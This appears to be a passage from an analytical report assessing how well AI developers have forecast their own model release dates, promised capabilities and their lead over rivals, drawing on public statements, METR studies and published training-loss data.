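A late release is evidence of a bad forecast only if the developer misjudged how long the work would take or how well it would go. Behemoth is the clearest example, because Meta's engineers struggled to improve the model's capabilities enough. Insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also described a fairly serious training failure at DeepSeek in mid-2025, when the company was adapting to different chips. But the failure happened about a year before DeepSeek promised V4 for mid-July 2026, so it doesn't explain why the company missed that date.

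Altman said GPT-5 was delayed because OpenAI had found it could make the model much better than it first thought, integrating everything was harder than expected, and the company needed enough computing capacity to meet demand. Underestimating the difficulty of integration was a plain forecasting error. Choosing to build a better model was a change of plan, and waiting for capacity was partly a commercial decision.

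OpenAI's open-weight model came out 36 days late, and roughly half of that delay went on safety testing. In June 2025, Altman attributed the delay to unexpected progress that needed more time. By July, the company planned to launch in the week ending 18 July. Just before that week, Altman announced that the team needed longer for safety tests and didn't know how much longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The model came out 18 days after the end of the planned week.

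Even a delay for safety testing doesn't fully excuse a missed forecast. A developer knows that it will test its model, so allowing too little time for this is the same kind of mistake as underestimating training. Outsiders also have only the developer's word for why a model is late, and citing unexpected progress or caution sounds better than saying that the model doesn't work yet.

Government intervention is a more convincing excuse for a late release. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the Trump administration asked it to, and Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the wide release would follow that Thursday. Because the model existed before most customers could use it, the date of the wide release is little evidence of how well OpenAI had predicted its own research. An export-control order, like the one the US government used against Anthropic's models in 2026, can also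 keep a finished model from customers.

It's hard to tell what has delayed Grok 5. Musk said his team had spent about six to eight months rewriting the software it uses to train and run models, according to 凤凰网. If he didn't foresee that work when he gave his dates, the delay is partly a forecasting error. But his company also leases computing capacity to Anthropic, under an agreement that covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Axios noted that the company may eventually have to choose between leasing capacity to competitors and using it for its own models. A delay caused by leasing would result from a business decision rather than a forecasting error.

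Developers can also meet a date by changing what they release. Nusca thought Meta might release Behemoth sooner by limiting its capabilities. Musk described Grok 5 in November 2025 as a model with 6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By April 2026 his company was training one model of that size and another with 10 trillion, and 凤凰网 notes that Musk didn't say which would become Grok 5. He could have met his date by giving the name to a smaller model. A release date is therefore a worse measure of progress than a fixed test that the model must pass.

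### Could outsiders have done better?

One way to judge a developer's release date is to compare it with prediction market odds from the day the developer gave the date. Using odds from the week before a launch would be unfair to the developer, because by then traders have seen leaks and test versions, and some may be insiders.

The developer's confidence would also matter. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Seven of the nine releases in the table missed their dates. If we treat each date as a forecast made with 100% confidence, the developers' average score is 7/9, or 0.78. Someone who knew nothing and gave every date a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

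Treating the dates as certainties is harsh, since some were probably targets. If each date instead meant a 65% chance, the success rate that Google recommended for its staff's objectives, the score is 0.36, which is still worse than giving every date a 50% chance. But this counts Grok 4.6, which was five days late, as just as bad a miss as Grok 5. If releases up to a month late count as on time, five were on time, three were late and Grok 4.8 is undecided. The score on the eight decided cases is then 0.23, slightly better than giving every date a 50% chance. For most of these models, the dates indicate the month of release fairly well but the exact day poorly.

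Grok 5 missed Musk's first date, so if his promise is read as certain, traders who gave that date any odds below 100% would have forecast better than he did. Moonshot's date for the Kimi K3 weights was exactly right, so traders could at best have matched it.

Knowing about past delays would not have helped much with Grok 5 either. In August 2025, an outsider who knew that Grok 3 had taken about a quarter longer than promised could have added a quarter to Musk's estimate for Grok 5 and predicted February 2026. That would have been closer than Musk's estimate of the end of 2025, but still wrong by more than nine months. Outsiders also tend to start from what the developer has said. In December 2025, Buntz (2025) was sceptical about the model in *Grok-5* but still repeated a rumored release in the first quarter of 2026, which was also xAI's plan.

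### What a slip leaves unknown about rivals

Musk's forecast for Grok 3 was 1.6 months too early, an error of −1.6, so his self-other gap, G, was e(rival) + 1.6. If he had predicted a competitor's next release correctly, G would be +1.6 and he would have overestimated his lead. If his forecast for that release had also been 1.6 months too early, G would be zero. If it had been 3 months too early, G would be −1.4 and he would have underestimated his lead.

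All of these possibilities are plausible. In January 2025, TMTPOST quoted some analysts who blamed the Grok 3 delay on xAI's small team, which would have slowed only xAI. TMTPOST itself favored the explanation that making models bigger was yielding smaller improvements than before, which would have slowed every developer and might have made Musk too optimistic about all of them.

Musk's more recent remarks don't provide the missing date. In November 2026 he called Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, admitted that Grok 4.8 was not as good and said Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5. He was comparing a model he hopes to release in early 2027 with one Anthropic had already released. Within weeks, people were sharing work they believed came from a test version of Opus 5.6. We can't work out how far ahead or behind Musk thinks he is without also knowing what he expects Anthropic to have released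 by the time Grok 5 comes out.

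## Do capabilities arrive when developers say they will?

A model can come out on schedule but do much less than its developer promised. Promised capabilities are harder to check than release dates, because someone has to judge whether they have arrived. On a loose reading, a capability has arrived once it exists for some teams or some tasks, while a strict reading requires it to hold for everything the promise seems to cover. Most of the claims below that have come due were met on time, or nearly so, on the loose reading, but only one was clearly met on time on the strict reading. As with the release dates, we can compare promises with outcomes in these cases, but none includes a separate date for a rival.

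### OpenAI's research intern

The best-documented case is the automated research intern that OpenAI planned for September 2026. Altman announced it in October 2025 and said it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Pachocki described a tool that could take on larger research projects with limited human supervision, from forming hypotheses to writing up results, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He also said the near-term goal was an intern that could handle complete packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments.

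When OpenAI declared success ten months later, it used a definition that was easier to meet, because it allowed human direction and left out the GPUs and the follow-on experiments. Part of Pachocki's description may have applied to the full AI researcher planned for 2028, but the intern was meant to handle the complete packages of work.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent is an AI program that writes and runs code on its own, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output per human day. But the figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is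 Here*, also cautioned against reading the figure as three extra researchers.

The success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July 2026, although the longer tasks often needed human help. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome. In late September Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

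Those numbers would be poor for an independent researcher, but human interns need plenty of help too. A direct test would give the system and human interns the same tasks. The closest evidence is a July 2026 remark by Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, who told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. If that is enough, OpenAI met its goal about two months early. However, Brown works for OpenAI and was stating a preference, not reporting the results of an experiment.

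By its own grading, OpenAI met the goal as it defined it in 2026, but its figures don't show that it met the goal as Pachocki described it in 2025. Altman called the date a goal when he announced it, but in his September 2026 keynote he told developers that the company had predicted it. Relabeling goals as predictions only after meeting them makes a company's forecasting record look better than it is.

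The same dispute could arise over the automated AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when Altman was asked in 2025 when AGI would arrive, he said OpenAI's goal was to build that researcher and "define what that means". Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In September 2026 OpenAI reported strong progress, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output. The company could avoid another dispute by publishing now how often people may step in and who will check the result.

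### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The 90% forecast therefore had a deadline of 10 September 2025.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The blogger jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, judged the claim false "in the relevant sense". The AI safety group Redwood Research read the claim more generously, as applying only to Anthropic. About seven months after the forecast, the group's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide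 share was probably closer to 90% with single-use scripts included.

Amodei has assessed the forecast several times. In September 2025 he said Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it held for many teams but "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told Patel in the interview *We are near the end of the exponential* that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", and called it "a very weak criterion".

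Anthropic later published better figures in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. This probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code is auto-generated. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code count. So the forecast was about right if such code is included, but merged code alone may not have reached 90% until more than eight months after the deadline.

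One miss of this kind is weak evidence of bias. A Redwood Research post suggested that "three to six months" could mean a 65% chance within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. The post's author had expected the forecast to fail and estimated beating Amodei by a little over one bit, which means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability he gave it.

Amodei's twelve-month claim came due in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that by January, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. The claim had therefore come true early for some engineers, though not for the company as a whole. Amodei had only said "may", but Entrepreneur reported that AI would write every line of code within a year, and a caption in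 Fortune (2025) also dropped the "may". Anyone who scores the press reports instead of the transcript will mark Amodei wrong for a prediction he didn't make.

This forecast also suggests how a developer could misjudge itself and others differently. Amodei spoke about code in general but defended the claim with evidence from Anthropic and its customers. If he generalized from his own engineers, who have strong reasons to use Claude, he may have been nearly right about Anthropic and far too early about everyone else. But a commenter on jessicata's review expected AI to write a larger share of the code at companies that do more routine work. Most of those companies aren't Anthropic's rivals, so the forecast doesn't give a value for G.

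### Engineers and agents in 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. The same month, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce.

Cherny's experience suggests that AI could write a mid-level engineer's code by the end of 2025. But Anthropic expects its more experienced employees to take a goal and work out the approach themselves, and Claude was much weaker at that. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from about 26% around November 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff also thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. If May 2026 counts as the arrival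 date, Zuckerberg's forecast was about five months too early on the strict reading. But this evidence comes from Anthropic, and Meta may have reached this level at a different time.

In April 2025 Zuckerberg made a narrower claim. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's internal work on coding agents, not counting autocomplete. That window closed in October 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. If Meta kept pace, Zuckerberg was right, but confirming that would require Meta's own figure.

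Altman's forecast looks less accurate inside his own company than outside it. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using agents only modestly. The agents' total running time did not exceed the researchers' own working time until June. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was eight times the 2024 level, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Agents had therefore joined some workforces by Altman's deadline, but most of the change in output came in 2026. On a strict reading, his forecast was about six months too early, though he had hedged it with "may".

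### Claims that came true early

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work by themselves for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The evaluator METR measures something close to this by estimating how long a person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours around March 2026, about three months ahead of Schrittwieser's date. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

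His forecast was too cautious because progress sped up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and getting from there to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. Models would have reached eight hours around August 2026 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, but around January 2026 at the newer rate of one every four months. However, a strict reader would want an AI worker to succeed more than half the time, and in September 2026 OpenAI's models still needed help with most day-long research tasks.

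In 2025, OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. By September 2026, according to Patwardhan, its models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. That meets the 2026 forecast. Some of the results may already be significant enough to meet the 2028 forecast too. If so, OpenAI was too pessimistic by more than a year.

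Amodei was also right, or at least not too optimistic, about dangerous capabilities. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3 in 2025. Anthropic uses this label for models that could let an unskilled person do work on dangerous weapons that now takes something like a PhD in virology. The company applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but as a precaution, before it had established whether the model was that capable. Even Anthropic therefore couldn't say exactly when the milestone was reached.

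### AI that outperforms people

Musk's forecasts are the easiest to call wrong. In 2024 he said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which jessicata rated mostly false. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". As of 7 December 2026, that forecast had just over three weeks left to come true. AI is already superhuman at breaking into computer systems, as Pachocki wrote in September, but people at OpenAI were still setting the research priorities and deciding which results to pursue. Being better than people at one task can't be enough to meet Musk's definition, since chess computers had already achieved that in the 1990s.

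Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is harder to score because the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have given so many dates. On its website, Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that can match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital tool a remote worker can, work by itself for up to weeks at a time, and control physical equipment through digital connections. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

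| When | Source | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic's website | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the White House | "As soon as" late 2026 or 2027 |
| March 2025 | Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations | In two to four years, with 70–80% confidence |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay on AI's "adolescence" | Possibly in two years |
| June 2026 | Amodei's policy essay | Likely if scaling continues for another year or two |

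The website said that Anthropic "expects" powerful AI by those dates, but the submission it summarized, Anthropic (2025), said only that such systems "could emerge" then. The January date comes from a Semafor report.

Whether the forecast has slipped depends on which March 2025 version is used for comparison. The middle of the June 2026 range is around December 2027, almost a year later than the middle of the website's range, which is around January 2027. But Amodei's answer at the Council on Foreign Relations pointed to a range of March 2027 to March 2029. The middle of that range is March 2028, about three months later than the June 2026 date.

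The website's deadline is still a few months away. AI has made a strong start on the first property, at least in mathematics, and METR's results show that models can do tasks that take people more than a day. But in May 2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. Progress may be speeding up. In September Amodei said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*).

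Amodei's spending plans may be a better guide to his beliefs than his essays. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing capacity if a "country of geniuses" was so close. Amodei replied that a company that bought enough for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if it arrived in mid-2028. He also thought AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size could ruin a company that staked all its money on the date, though it matters little in a long-run forecast.

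Other leaders' dates are further off. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding test for AGI, which was that a system should invent its own scientific hypotheses instead of only proving existing ones. He thought that was probably three to five years away, which means 2028 to 2030. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance within three years. His forecast will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives, so it can help us assess his judgment only as part of a longer series. Amodei's two-to-four-year forecast is bolder. Assuming he is 75% confident, he will score 0.06 if powerful AI arrives by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

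### Are narrow goals safer?

| Claim | Deadline | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, perhaps two months early | Unproven |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Met within about a month | Missed |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Met for some engineers | Missed |
| Amodei: models may reach ASL-3 | End of 2025 | Met seven months early | Unproven |
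| Zuckerberg: AI works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Met | About five months late |
| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code for Meta's agents | October 2026 | Met, if Meta kept pace | Unproven |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change output | End of 2025 | Met | About six months late |
| Schrittwieser: AI works a full day by itself | Mid-2026 | Met three months early | Missed |
| OpenAI: very small discoveries | End of 2026 | Met | Met |
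| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | Missed |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Not met by 7 December | Not met by 7 December |

These cases offer little evidence that developers predict narrow, measurable goals better than broad ones. Four of the claims are measurable: three about shares of code and one about an eight-hour day. All four came true on the loose reading, compared with five of the other seven, and the two that failed were both Musk's. On the strict reading, none of the four is a confirmed success. The only claim that came true on both readings, about very small discoveries, is vague but modest.

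These claims are famous ones, not a random sample. As jessicata points out, people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. The comparison also leaves out most of the broadest claims because their target dates haven't arrived.

One clear advantage of narrow goals is that people can measure how badly a forecast missed. Amodei predicted 90% and Redwood Research estimated 50%, so the two sides could debate the figure and check it again six months later. With a broad goal like "smarter than any human at anything", nobody can say how far short AI was at the end of 2025.

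A developer can judge itself more generously than a rival even when the goal is measurable. Suppose the AI-written share of code at two identical labs reaches 90% in October 2025 if throwaway scripts count, but not until June 2026 if only merged code counts. If each lab applies the first standard to itself and the second to its rival, each will believe it is eight months ahead. Their perceived leads will add up to 16 months, whereas they would add up to zero if both labs used the same standard throughout.

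## How well can a developer see its own progress?

Over a few months, a developer can probably forecast its own progress better than a rival's, because it knows far more about its own work. The advantage shrinks over longer periods because the people doing the work tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The evidence compares insiders with outsiders, or what people believed with what researchers measured. None of it compares a developer's forecast for itself with its forecast for a rival.

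### What each side can see

| | About itself | About a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Test scores for every model, released or not | Released models only |
| Training | Results at every stage of every run | Papers, and guesses based on released models |
| Setbacks | Failed runs as they happen | Leaks, often months later |
| Computing power | The chips it has and its plans for them | Chip purchases and data centers that become public |
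| People and methods | What each team is trying | Hiring, and whatever new recruits reveal |

Developers think their private information about their progress would help their competitors a lot. In 2026 METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

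Public information about a developer can mislead its rivals. A rival might estimate Anthropic's progress from the computing power Anthropic seems to have, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate how much computing power its models need. Most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

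### Models in use but not released

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long developers typically use a model in-house before releasing it. The best evidence comes from charts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. They include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

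The August model had therefore existed for at least three months without a release. This doesn't show that three months is the normal lag, because Anthropic may never release that model and the evidence covers only three models from one company. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR recorded the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees. METR could probably measure the lag better by subtracting that date from the release date of each released model.

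If a rival releases models three months after building them, a developer that mistakes the latest release for the rival's best model will overestimate its own lead by three months. When progress speeds up, the same lag hides a bigger difference in capability.

### OpenAI's training loss

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 40%, the loss on this token is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. If it is 50%, the loss is about 0.69. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

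Developers rarely publish this figure for their best models, but OpenAI did on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which acknowledges that the data give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that OpenAI had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for newer models. In terms of Raschka's example, the typical probability that a model assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

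Most of the recent improvement came in a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The change in rate would have made a rival's forecast badly wrong. OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 33 months at the old rate but less than five at the new one. If the new rate lasts, a rival that correctly guessed the model's loss but assumed the old rate would have predicted a date for reaching 0.70 that was about 28 months too late.

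Before the post came out, outsiders could not have known these losses, or how much better OpenAI's latest internal model was than its released ones. OpenAI's researchers also saw the improvement earlier than the chart suggests, because Cotra and colleagues dated the models by their release. Pachocki seems to have used this knowledge at the launch of GPT-5.5, when he promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as tokenfeed reported. He was right, but he gave no date, so the timing of his forecast can't be scored.

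Outsiders did have some relevant information, however. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains the jump. People in the field knew that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation is reasonable, but gw offered it after seeing the data. A forecast of the jump based on the same facts would have been better evidence of what outsiders knew.

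Public benchmarks also showed a speed-up at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of comments, points out that Anthropic's scores on a public index of many benchmarks began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Seeing this did not require access to internal models, though a rival relying on releases would have seen it late.

Even someone who knows a model's loss has to guess what the model will be able to do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Loss had also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly (Don't Worry About the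 Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The same article mentions a worry that the sudden drop in loss in 2026 is partly a measurement artifact. It calls this unlikely, but OpenAI's test set is small.

Anthropic published its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two companies can now see how quickly each other's loss is falling, but they can't tell who is ahead by comparing the numbers directly, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

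### Feeling faster than one is

To forecast its own progress well, a developer must know where it stands and judge how fast it is moving. At AI companies, that pace increasingly depends on how much AI speeds up the staff.

People can badly misjudge their own progress. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

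The slowdown may have ended, since AI tools have improved. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (confidence interval for the change in working time, −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Neither result was clearly different from zero.

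METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit of AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. So the people and tasks that AI helped most were the most likely to be missing.

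The mistaken impressions matter more here than the slowdown. The 2025 trial is the only study METR (2026) knows of that measured both the perceived and the actual speed-up for the same people. The best evidence that programmers misjudge their own speed therefore comes from 16 people, none of whom had today's tools or worked with them all day at an AI company.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 gives another reason for doubt. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. Both can be true, because people can use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

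### Staff estimates at Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. In its system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

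In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts the employees' fourfold figure and says Anthropic didn't explain what it meant. Redwood's best guess was that AI was as useful as having everyone work about 1.55 times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Earlier staff surveys were even weaker evidence, with fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey cited there provided little evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

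By October the staff's estimates had tripled. According to Brinsa, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

Measured output has grown less than that. Code is only part of research, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code means for a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, real code output has grown only 4.4 times, and a more detailed version of the model puts the total gain at 1.84 to 2.08 times. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 times.

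METR measured Anthropic's progress more directly, using the company's scores on a combination of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

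A poll result of 12 and a measured 2 don't necessarily contradict each other, because faster staff still have to wait for chips. Redwood uses a rough formula for this:

speed of AI progress = 2/3 × (speed of staff)^0.55 + 1/3

If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed of progress to about 1.8 times what it was. The formula then implies that AI makes staff about 4 times as fast, a third of what the poll suggested. But Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and an exponent of 0.3 implies that AI makes staff about 14 times as fast. The poll may well exaggerate the effect of AI, but these figures aren't enough to show that it does.

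Anthropic as a company seems to have been more careful than its staff. In its public August report, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa. METR later reached a similar result, but it relied on Anthropic's data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The agreement does suggest that a developer can correct for its employees' impressions by measuring its progress. But even with its private data, Anthropic couldn't say with confidence whether the factor was above or below 2.

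### When does inside knowledge win?

Suppose Lab A knows exactly where it stands but trusts a staff survey's estimate that AI makes everyone 4 times as fast, when the true figure is Redwood's 1.55. By Redwood's formula, Lab A will think AI progress is 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI, when it is really about 1.18 times as fast. It will then expect to reach its milestones in about two-thirds of the time they really take. Suppose also that its information about Lab B is three months old, so it thinks Lab B has three more months of work left than Lab B really does. The table shows the resulting errors in months if both labs are really the same distance from the milestone.

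| Actual time to the milestone | Error about itself | Error about B, if it judges B's speed correctly | G | Error about B, if it overrates B's speed equally | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −1 | +3 | +4 | +1 | +2 |
| 9 months | −3 | +3 | +6 | −1 | +2 |
| 24 months | −8 | +3 | +11 | −6 | +2 |

In this example, Lab A predicts when it will reach a milestone less than nine months away better than an outsider who judges the lab's speed correctly but has three-month-old information. Beyond nine months, the outsider predicts better because the lab's error about its own speed outweighs its newer information. The nine-month threshold depends on the assumed numbers, and a lab that measured its speed instead of trusting the survey would keep its advantage for longer.

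Both problems push up G, Lab A's estimate of its lead, because old information makes Lab B look slow and the staff survey makes Lab A look fast. The overestimate is much smaller if Lab A assumes that AI speeds up Lab B just as much, which is a natural assumption when both use similar tools. Most of the error about speed then cancels out, and the remaining error comes mainly from the delay in learning what Lab B has built.

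## How accurate have developers been about their rivals?

Developers that were ahead have usually estimated their lead roughly correctly, while those that were behind have usually promised to catch up sooner than they did or made themselves look closer to the front than independent tests found. In the few private documents that have become public, people were more likely to overrate a rival. But these patterns are based on 15 famous cases.

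These cases compare a developer with its rivals, unlike release dates and capability promises. Hardly any of them give separate dates for the two sides, but G is the error in the perceived lead, so we can still calculate it from a claim to be eight months ahead if someone has measured the real lead.

### Measuring a lead in months

To measure a lead, evaluators first put all the models on one scale. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

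p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It reports ability in points, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

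Looking up when the leader first reached the follower's score converts the gap between them from points into months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the company's lag at eight months.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the date used to measure the gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with the best released closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 52 days when it began selling access to the model on 23 October.

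A developer's lag behind a rival grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. If it releases a model every four months and is two months behind at each launch, its lag rises from two months to six between releases and averages four, even though the company could truthfully say at every launch that it was two months behind.

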